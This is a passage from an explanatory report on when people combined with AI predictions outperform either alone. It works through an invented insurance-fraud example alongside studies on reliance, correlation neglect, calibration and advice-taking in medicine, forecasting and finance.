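| Experienced handler | 70 | 80 to 92 | 10 to 22 |
| Rational agent who sees the whole file | 92 | 92 | 0 |

How far the handler can go beyond 80 depends on what they know that the model has missed.

Real people leave some of the information in a case unused, and Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A *misinformed* agent acts as if they had seen a less informative version of the case. An explanation can help if its relationship to the truth is easier to work out than that of the raw file. A *misoptimising* agent has the right probabilities but doesn't reliably choose the best action given them.

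Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, found that advice can worsen a rational agent's decisions, even though the agent can ignore it, when learning more after seeing the advice takes effort. For example, the advice may leave a doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the treatment. The doctor is no worse off once the saved effort is counted, but the patient may be. For a broad class of assumptions about the effort that learning takes, Chen, Lin and Huang prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as fraudulent and honest. It can happen with three, so their proof doesn't cover an investigator choosing among five causes of a fire.

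### Three values to compare

Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation. The table gives each one for the claims. The last row has the label in place of an explanation and uses the handler's score of 76 with the labels on screen.

| Value | Definition | Claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Rational agent with the full case, minus rational agent with no signal | 92 − 50 = 42 |
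| Human-complementary | Rational agent with the full case, minus rational agent who sees only people's unaided decisions | 92 − 70 = 22 |
| Behavioural | People's actual score with the display, minus their score without it | 76 − 70 = 6 |

Estimating the theoretic value requires only past cases with known answers. Estimating the human-complementary value also requires people's unaided decisions on those cases, and estimating the behavioural value requires an experiment. An organisation can estimate them in that order and stop if either of the first two is close to zero.

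The theoretic value measures how much anyone could gain by telling cases apart and, despite its name, doesn't depend on any explanation. Guo and colleagues estimated it for the biopsy decision from two hospital datasets of patient records and chest X-rays, with a score of 0.5 for doing no biopsy. The best use of the patient's features added about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. That is the most an explanation could help a doctor gain over treating every patient alike. The explanations they tested contained much less information than this on their own.

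The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the unaided decisions had captured almost none of the available gain. But Guo and colleagues generated those decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports instead of using real biopsy decisions, so the figure is a poor guide to what doctors miss.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate. Every claim file is unique, so an agent that memorised the insurer's record would appear to score 100. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and keep a grouping only if the agent does nearly as well on cases held back from the calculation. Grouping discards detail, so the best achievable score may be higher than the estimate, and people who see the original cases could even beat the estimate.

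Guo and colleagues then applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the attainable value, and explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Nearly all of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions had missed, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

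Researchers could have predicted this difference from a cheap pilot without explanations, although Guo and colleagues made the calculation after the results were known. In the hotel study, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, even though random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people used the information in an explanation.

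### What the decider must add

To beat the model, the handler must contribute something the labels lack. Different mistakes are not enough on their own. For example, a handler whose errors are independent of the model's could be right on 70% of the claims the model gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong.

| | Handler right | Handler wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 56 | 24 |
| **Model wrong** | 14 | 6 |

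The handler and the model agree on 62 claims, and the model is right on 56 of those (90%). They disagree on 38, and the model is right on 24 of those (63%). Following the model is the best policy in both cases, so the score stays at 80, though the handler's answer does show how far to trust each label.

At least one of the two is right on 94 claims, and studies often report this kind of figure as what a combination could achieve. The supplement to *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares an AI system with a majority vote of experts on 89 research pitches. Both were right on 24, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. At least one was right on 78% of the pitches, against 63% for the AI alone. According to the supplement, this upper bound does not provide a usable rule for choosing between them. Always choosing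 the AI would have given the right answer on 71% of the 45 pitches where exactly one was right.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a fairer benchmark. A rational agent sees the case, the person's judgment and the model's prediction, and chooses which of the two answers to use. The benchmark compares the agent's score with the score from always using the same party's answer. If the agent knows only the two answers to each claim, both scores are 80, so there is nothing to gain from choosing between them case by case.

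Even so, the handler's independent opinion would be useful if one kind of mistake were worse than the other. Suppose the insurer refuses a claim only when it is at least 85% sure of fraud. A claim labeled "fraud" has an 80% probability of being fraudulent, so the label alone never justifies a refusal. When the handler also says "fraud", the probability rises to 90% (28 of 31 claims).

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each independently detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83% chance. If treatment requires high confidence, neither opinion is much use without the other.

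When all mistakes are equally serious, the handler has to know where the model is weak. Suppose 20 of the claims involve water damage, and the handler used to be a plumber. On those 20, the handler is right 18 times and the model 12. On the other 80, the model is right 68 times and the handler 52, so the totals are still 80 for the model and 70 for the handler. If the handler decides the water claims and follows the model on the rest, the score is 18 plus 68, or 86.

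The handler's overall accuracy hasn't changed. The gain comes from a group of claims that the handler can recognise before knowing the answers. A handler who picks the wrong group will lower the total. If they take over 20 fire claims on which they are right 13 times and the model is right 17 times, the total drops to 76.

The insurer can use past verdicts to choose which groups of claims to hand over, but a lead of 18 to 12 on 20 claims may be luck, especially if the insurer searched many kinds of claim to find it. The insurer should check whether the lead holds on new claims from the same group.

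The handler's overrides on water claims are right more often than wrong, so these claims satisfy the human correction condition. Campagner and colleagues counted overrides in seven clinical studies. In the table, an override is right if the clinician kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, and wrong if the clinician kept a wrong first answer when the AI was correct.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
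|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

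The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in the last three studies, the same three in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Across the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 86% of the readings where they had been right and the AI wrong, but also in 66% of the readings where they had been wrong and the AI right. These counts don't fit well with Campagner and colleagues' explanation of the failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A stronger AI also leaves fewer errors to correct.

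The knee scans look a lot like the invented claims with independent errors. The AI was right 92% of the time when the radiologist's first answer agreed with it, and 56% of the time when it didn't. A radiologist with no other way to tell when the AI was wrong would therefore have done best by always accepting its answer.

### Why confidence doesn't settle disagreements

The "no free lunch" theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out simply trusting whoever is more confident. A different set of 100 invented claims shows how trusting the more confident one can fail. The handler and the model each put the probability of fraud at either 80% or 30%.

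| Handler's probability | Model's probability | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 30% | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 80% | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 30% | 15 | 25 |

The handler and the model are both calibrated. The handler gives 50 claims an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and 40 of them are; the handler gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 of them are. The same is true of the model. Working alone, each is right on 75 of the 100 claims.

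In the middle rows, 80% is the more confident opinion because it is further from 50%. Someone who trusts the more confident party would therefore call all 20 of those claims fraudulent, when all of them are honest. The score would drop to 65, lower than either party's score alone. Averaging the probabilities gives 55% on those claims and leads to the same mistakes. Someone who had seen the table would call a claim honest whenever the two parties disagreed, and would score 85.

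Peng and colleagues prove their result by constructing situations of this kind. A simple rule can still work when there are many judges whose errors are independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which they cite, a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them, provided each is right more often than not. With only a handler and a model, there is no majority when they disagree.

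### Private information

A handler with private information, such as what a claimant said on the phone, could in principle beat even a rational agent who has only the file.

Guo and colleagues suggest a way to detect this from records. Their method estimates how well a rational agent could do with the model's inputs alone, then how well it could do with people's unaided decisions as well. If the second estimate is higher, the handler has something to contribute. The decisions reflect information that the inputs lack or, in complicated cases, possibly a detail in the file that was lost when similar cases were grouped.

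It is harder to build a system that asks for that contribution at the right time. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that send each case either to a person or to a model. The component that routes the cases must identify the ones that each handles better. The paper shows that this becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible to do fully when the person relies on information that the system can't observe. An insurer could automatically send water claims to the former plumber, but software that has only the file can't pick out the claims on which the phone call was revealing, so the handler has to decide when to step in.

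### Overlapping evidence

The handler and the model often use the same evidence. A handler notices that a claimant made three claims last year and suspects fraud. The screen then shows "fraud", and the handler takes this as confirmation, even though the model flagged the claim because of those same three claims. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same facts.

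Amin and colleagues show that the effect of AI advice equals the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from using the advice badly. Advice makes decisions worse when that loss is larger than the value added.

In their main model, a person estimates a number, such as the cost of a repair, and loses the square of the error. The person and the AI each average some of the available clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so a higher number is better. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's and τ_A for the AI's, and let *T* be the sum of the three. A person who treats the AI's estimate as wholly independent then has an expected loss of

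1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The first term is the loss if the estimates were independent, and the second is the added loss from their overlap. The table applies Amin and colleagues' formulas to a case where τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already knows 60% of the AI's clues. Lower numbers are better.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting shared clues twice | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
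|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (weak) | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 (moderate) | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 (strong) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A person who double-counts does slightly worse with the weak AI than alone. With the moderate AI, they achieve complementary performance. With the strong AI, they still improve, but would do better to let the AI decide. Someone who allowed for the overlap would outperform both the unaided person and the AI alone in every row.

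More generally, if a person already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, its advice helps even if they double-count what they know. If they know more than half and double-count it, the advice does harm unless the AI's precision is above a threshold. Once the shared portion passes a second limit, three quarters with these numbers, the double-counting person with the AI is never the best of the three options.

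Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, leaving the person out will eventually be better, unless people learn to use the advice better. This depends on their argument that the overlap in a field stays roughly constant as models improve, because newer models draw more clues from the same pool. The overlap could change if, for example, the insurer gave the model transcripts of its phone calls. They leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to others.

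### When nobody knows how good the model is

These calculations require knowing how the model's outputs relate to the truth, but a new model or task may have no past verdicts to learn this from. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person could still be certain of gaining from the advice.

Byun and Wilder assume that a person can collect plenty of AI predictions and compare them with their own, but doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. The person can work out which part of the AI's answer was not predictable from their own, and move their estimate slightly in that direction. Byun and Wilder prove that this helps if the AI's answers have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's.

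If the AI's and the person's errors are positively correlated, the AI's surprising answers may be mistakes that the person partly shares. A gain can still be guaranteed, but only if the AI is more accurate or the person less accurate, in proportion to the correlation. By contrast, someone who knows exactly how both sets of answers relate to the truth can gain from any new information.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The 0.96 probably overstates how similar human and model judgments are. When a question has a yes-or-no outcome, everyone who was unsure beforehand errs in the same direction, so some of the correlation comes from the question format.

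They also tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Asking it to argue against the obvious answer had the largest effect, lowering the correlation between the model's errors and people's to 0.50 on the forecasts and −0.34 on the experiments. On the experiments, the model's predictions became less accurate, but combining them with the human predictions gave a slightly better result than before. The most accurate model is therefore not always the most useful to people. The gains were small, though, and none of the other instructions made the correlation negative.

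Other measurements are more encouraging. On a set of AI safety questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people scored 62.5% and a model scored 65.3%. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models and at 0.60 between two models, so a person was a better source of second opinions than another model. Choosing perfectly between the human and AI answers would have scored 78% to 79%, which is again an upper bound on what a real method could score.

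Results vary this much between tasks, so a figure from someone else's study is a weak basis for a decision. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure how far its clinicians' errors overlap with a language model's on its own cases before deploying the model. They argue that a second opinion reduces errors only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. The claims example suggests that even different errors may not be enough.

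### How much of the information people use

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the rational benchmark to measure what each party contributes. It estimates how much a rational agent's score would rise if the agent saw a new signal in addition to someone's decisions. A small rise means either that the signal is useless for the task or that the person has already used its information.

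They applied this to an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes (AI-made fakes). The total available information was the AI's predictions, people's unaided judgments and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

| Source | Share of the attainable information value |
|---|---|
| AI predictions | about 65% |
| People alone | about 15% |
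| People who saw the AI predictions | about 30% |

Seeing the predictions doubled the value of people's judgments, but more than half of the information in the predictions was still missing from those judgments. These figures measure how much a rational agent could learn from each set of answers, so they correct for people who were consistently too confident or too cautious. The model's accuracy, also about 65%, is a separate figure. The total includes only seven features that researchers labelled by hand, so the true total could be higher and all three shares lower.

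The method can also show which information people or the AI fail to use. Information about whether a face flickered would have improved people's judgments more than the AI's predictions, while information about whether the video showed someone with dark skin would have improved the AI's predictions more.

Guo, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicts which model will help people more. They asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Everyone saw six features of each house, but the researchers had relabeled two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so people could make little use of them. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that both models had an average error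 of about 14%.

They calculated that, after the best use of people's own guesses, the first model could cut the remaining error by 4.6 percentage points and the second by 2.0. In the experiment, people's errors fell by 6.2 points with the first model and 6.0 with the second. The calculation ranked the models correctly, but the actual difference between them was 0.2 points, compared with the calculated 2.6.

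The gap was wider among people who also saw an explanation highlighting the features that let the model add most to human guesses. Their errors fell by 6.9 points with the first model and 5.3 with the second. With the first model, an ordinary SHAP explanation did no better than showing the prediction alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues had built the advantage into this task by disguising the two features, so the result shows that such an explanation can work when a model clearly has information that people lack. In most workplaces, somebody would first have to find out whether the model has such information.

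## Expect how decisions move when the output appears

Once an insurer has worked out how much its labels could add, it still needs to know how much of that its handlers will use. Earlier experiments give a rough forecast.

### The average effect

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues started from 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. This rule makes it possible to measure both augmentation and complementary performance, but it excludes tasks that either people or AI cannot do alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

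The review reports each effect as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people working alone.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
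| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, the AI helped people, but whichever of the two was better would have done better still without the other.

The last two rows have opposite signs because they use different baselines. Where people were better than the AI, the row compares people using the AI with people working alone, and the AI improved their performance by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the row compares people using the AI with the AI alone, and they scored below it. These people still gained more over working alone (*g* = 0.74) than those in the first group, so the negative value is not evidence that a strong AI harms the people who use it.

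Together, these figures suggest that people with a stronger AI closed a little over half of the gap between their own score and the AI's. This estimate is rough because Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the two effects separately. The invented handler who goes from 70 to 76 with a model that scores 80 is fairly typical, but real results vary widely. The people who judged hotel reviews closed 14 of 18 points, and the radiologists who read knee scans closed about 1 of 4.

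Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They point out that the final scores can't be a simple average of the person's and the AI's scores, since an average never beats the better of the two. Their explanation is plausible, but the review doesn't test it.

People and models together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but slightly better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The second estimate is based on only 34 effects, so the true value could easily be zero. Adding an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference.

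Nearly all of the variation between experiments (about 98% for the comparison with the better party) reflects real differences between them rather than chance, so the overall average is a poor forecast for any particular system. The average is also dated, because all of these AI systems predate the second half of 2023. Current models are much stronger, so people are now less likely to be the better party. For a task on which the model clearly outperforms the staff, the insurer should start from the last row of the table and expect staff decisions to improve but still score well below the model alone. The same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI also found this pattern.

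### When people already have an answer

An average score doesn't show which decisions moved. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) recorded people's beliefs immediately before and after each piece of advice. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown process that produced the advice.) They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. After each answer, an "AI Assistant" classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and the participant could revise the estimate. Payment depended on a randomly chosen answer from before or after the advice, so participants had reason to take both seriously.

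The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. The table shows the average change for people who started out nearly certain and for people who were close to undecided.

| Belief that the person is over 21 | Advice | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Over 21 | less than 1 point |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | down 20 points, from 97.6% to 77.6% |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | down 8 points |
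| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | up 8 points |
| 10% or less | Over 21 | up 29 points, from 2.5% to 31.8% |
| 10% or less | Under 21 | similarly close to zero |

Advice had the largest effect when it contradicted a strong belief. It moved people who were close to undecided much less, and it had almost no effect when it confirmed a strong belief.

Bayes' rule implies nearly the opposite. The AI predicted "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. If this prediction were independent of what the participant had seen in the photograph, it should multiply the odds by 2.75, raising a belief of 45% to 69% and a belief of 2.5% to only about 7%. Participants moved about a third as far as they should have from 45%, and several times too far from 2.5%.

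The large moves may still have been sensible. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so many who reported near-certainty were probably overconfident. Someone who answers 2.5% but is wrong much more often than that has good reason to reconsider when an AI disagrees.

Kovach and colleagues compared several formulas for these revisions. One is a standard adjustment to Bayes' rule:

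odds after advice = *L*^β₁ × (odds before advice)^β₂

Here *L* is the factor by which the advice should multiply the odds, and Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. (The full version also allows for a general lean towards one answer.) The best fit was β₁ = 0.51 and β₂ = 0.78, so people gave the advice less weight than their own belief. But the formula fits badly at the extremes, because it implies that people who are almost certain barely move.

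A simpler rule fits the averages better. If the advice agrees with your side of 50%, keep your belief. If it disagrees, move partway towards 50%:

belief after advice = 0.44 × belief before advice + 0.56 × 50%

For a belief of 2.5%, the rule gives 29%, close to the observed 31.8%. A person who followed the rule exactly would never change a yes-or-no answer, because the new belief always stops short of 50%. Showing the output can therefore shift beliefs a lot without changing any decisions.

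The averages combine many beliefs that did not change with a few that moved a long way, so real participants did sometimes change sides. The belief did not change in 78.6% of the pairs. The average shift towards the advice was 7 points across all pairs, or about 33 points in the pairs where the belief changed. About one participant in twelve never revised an answer.

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI's accuracy was 76.3%. This closed about 30% of the gap, and most participants would have done better by copying the AI.

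Telling people how accurate the AI was did not significantly change their own final accuracy. Kovach and colleagues told 188 of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most people. Every piece of advice also came with the AI's success rates for people over and under 21. In a survey at the end, this group estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68%, and the group without the information estimated it at 67%. The two groups also revised their beliefs in much the same way.

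The novice in the claims example needed this kind of figure, but these participants read one and still underestimated the AI's accuracy by 8 points. An insurer should give handlers an accurate error rate, but it can't assume they will act on it.

### Experts who give the advice too little weight

Professionals make similar mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked radiologists to estimate the probability of various medical conditions from chest X-rays. The data cover 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses them. In one of the experiment's three designs, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four setups that varied whether they saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

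On average, the clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues (last revised November 2025) attribute the lack of improvement from the predictions to two errors. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own evidence, an error called correlation neglect.

In the claims example, giving the label too little weight can wipe out its benefit entirely. Suppose the handler is 70% sure of every answer, is right 70% of the time, and makes errors independently of the model. When the label disagrees, the chance that the handler is right falls to 37%, so the handler should switch. But a handler who gives the label half its proper weight (β₁ = 0.5 in the formula above, with β₂ = 1) is still 54% sure of the original answer. The handler therefore keeps it on all 38 claims where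 the label disagrees, and the score stays at 70.

The second error matters most when the label agrees with the handler. If the label is independent evidence, the handler's confidence should rise from 70% to 90%, and it rises to only 82% if the handler gives the label half weight. But if the model flagged the claim because of the same three earlier claims that made the handler suspicious, the right figure might be only 75%. The handler would then be too confident about this claim, even though they generally give the label too little weight.

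These two errors need different remedies, because urging handlers to trust the labels more would address the first but make the second worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct both errors, it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

That conclusion applies to radiologists who made these errors to this extent, and the result is worse than the average in the Vaccaro review. But people also give too little weight to advice from other people. Earlier research found that they typically move only about a third of the way towards the advice, when moving halfway would be more accurate.

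### When people have no answer of their own

People behave differently when they have little information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

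In the first four experiments, some participants could ask an AI model for its answer. In the fifth, the answer appeared on the screen automatically, which is closest to the situation of a handler who sees a label on every claim. Half of the participants in that experiment also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results for the average question. Subtracting the other two shares from 100% gives the share of wrong answers.

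| Condition | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer displayed, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer displayed, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

When people saw the AI's answers, almost all the "I don't know" responses disappeared, and so did most of the correct answers. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. With money at stake, the average participant would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 39 cents with it.

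The other four experiments gave similar results. When no money was at stake, participants answered "I don't know" to between 17% and 44% of questions without an AI, and to between 1% and 6% when they could consult one. They usually did consult it. In the two experiments that tested the effect of money, participants asked for advice on more than five of the six questions when no money was at stake, and on somewhat fewer when it was.

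One experiment also asked people how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose from 30 without the AI to 76 with it when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake. The share of correct answers fell from 28% without the AI to 10% with it when no money was at stake, and from 33% to 17% when money was at stake.

These results don't measure the net effect of showing AI advice, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong. They asked about details that people rarely write about online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. Three stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. If the advice had usually been right, the same willingness to follow it would have raised accuracy.

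Whether it is sensible to take advice depends on what you have reason to believe at the time, so following wrong advice can still be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been sensible delegation here because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Someone who believed that the AI was right 70% of the time, and had no idea about the turtle in an Italian cartoon, therefore had good reason to follow its answer. The experiments do show that people couldn't reliably tell when the AI was likely to be wrong.

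For an insurer, referring a claim to an investigator is the equivalent of saying "I don't know." If seeing a label makes handlers feel that every claim already has an answer, they may refer fewer of the claims that need a closer look. The insurer can easily check this by comparing referral rates with and without the labels.

Advice doesn't always raise confidence. In an experiment with 440 people, those who received AI advice that conflicted with their own judgment became less confident (Salvador, 2026, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*). The drop was larger among those who rejected the advice. Advice probably had a different effect on the film questions because many of the people who faced them hadn't already formed a judgment for it to contradict.

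*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how good and bad chatbot advice affects investment choices. Participants chose between two virtual index funds. One fund was always cheaper overall, though this wasn't obvious, and participants earned more for better choices (University of Bayreuth press release, 2026). The share of correct choices rose by over 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one.

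If those effects stayed the same whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, it would need to be right about 60% of the time to do more good than harm. The threshold will differ for other tasks and depends on how many people would have chosen correctly without help. To make the same calculation, an insurer would need to know how much handlers gain from a correct label, how much they lose from a wrong one, and how often each occurs.

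### People who would rather have a human adviser

In three experiments with more than 1,250 people, Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who distrust AI are less affected by it. They published the experiments in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Alexander Antipov described them in a Russian news report, *Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк* ("Hate neural networks? That doesn't stop them from influencing your wallet", 2026).

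Musso and Kappes first asked participants whether they would prefer financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. Participants then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. The AI's advice changed their investments about as much as the human advice did. In one of the experiments, people with less trust in AI were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's advice. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful.

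A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two similar investment experiments. In one, 138 people received advice over 32 rounds, and in the other, 578 people received advice over 26 rounds. The experiments reported in 2026 did not test whether the advice was good, so they show how much people changed their decisions but not whether they were right to do so.

Other researchers have found a similar gap between what people say about an adviser and what they do with the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both on everyday moral dilemmas. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, people preferred human forecasts about politics and algorithmic forecasts about economics, but neither preference affected how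 persuasive the advice was. Its persuasiveness depended on how far it was from their own estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

Attitudes towards AI can matter, though. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment where people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who received AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart, but there was no such pattern among those who received human guidance. The experiment measured how well people performed rather than how far the guidance changed their decisions, so enthusiasts may have been worse at noticing bad advice even if sceptics took just as much advice overall.

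A survey of handlers' opinions is therefore a poor way to predict how the labels will affect their decisions. Handlers who say they don't trust the model may still follow it, and the insurer can find out only by comparing their decisions before and after they see a label.

### How people can rely on a model too much and too little

Some of these researchers report that people follow AI too readily and others report that people give it too little weight, but the same person can do both on the same day.

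In the earlier example with independent errors, the handler and the model disagree on 38 claims. The model is right on 24 of these and the handler on 14. They also agree on 6 wrong answers. The table shows what happens if the handler switches to the model's answer on none of the disagreements, a random half of them, or all of them.

| Disagreements on which the handler switches | Final score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
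|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Half, at random | 75 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All | 80 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |

The handler in the middle row follows the model on most of the claims it gets wrong, which looks like serious over-reliance, but would still score higher by following it more. Any general increase in trust improves the score and also makes the over-reliance worse.

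A researcher's conclusion depends on which cases the experiment includes. The handler's score on the 20 claims with wrong labels falls from 14 to 7, so a researcher who tests only those claims reports that the labels do harm. If the researcher tests all 100 claims, the score rises from 70 to 75, and the report is that the handler makes too little use of the labels. Marcoccia and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment, while the age-guessing and radiology experiments were closer to the second.

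The only way to reduce both errors at once is to switch on the right claims, which takes some knowledge of *z*.

The strength of the person's own view also matters. People who had no answer to a film question took the AI's answer almost every time, while people who had just guessed the age of a face usually kept their guess. Part of this difference may come from the procedure. Participants in the age-guessing experiment had to record a guess before they saw the advice, and the pop-up reminded them that they didn't have to change it. Participants who answered the film questions gave only one answer. An insurer that shows the label as soon as a claim opens should probably expect more deference than the age-guessing results suggest.

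An average can also hide large differences between people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it did not. But some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Telling all staff to trust the AI more, or to question it more, would be wrong for one of these groups.

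The same data suggest that decisions in the first few weeks are a poor guide to later ones. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. Most experiments last a single session, so they would miss a change like this. The radiologists may have learned that the system was usually right, or they may have started checking its findings less carefully. To find out which, the hospital would need to establish the correct diagnosis for a sample of the scans and see whether the radiologists still rejected the wrong findings.

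## Choose what to show beside the prediction

The insurer can show the label alone, or add a confidence score, an explanation, a few facts from the file, or the model's error rate. Each addition takes time to read, so it should lead to better decisions than the label alone would.

### The bare prediction

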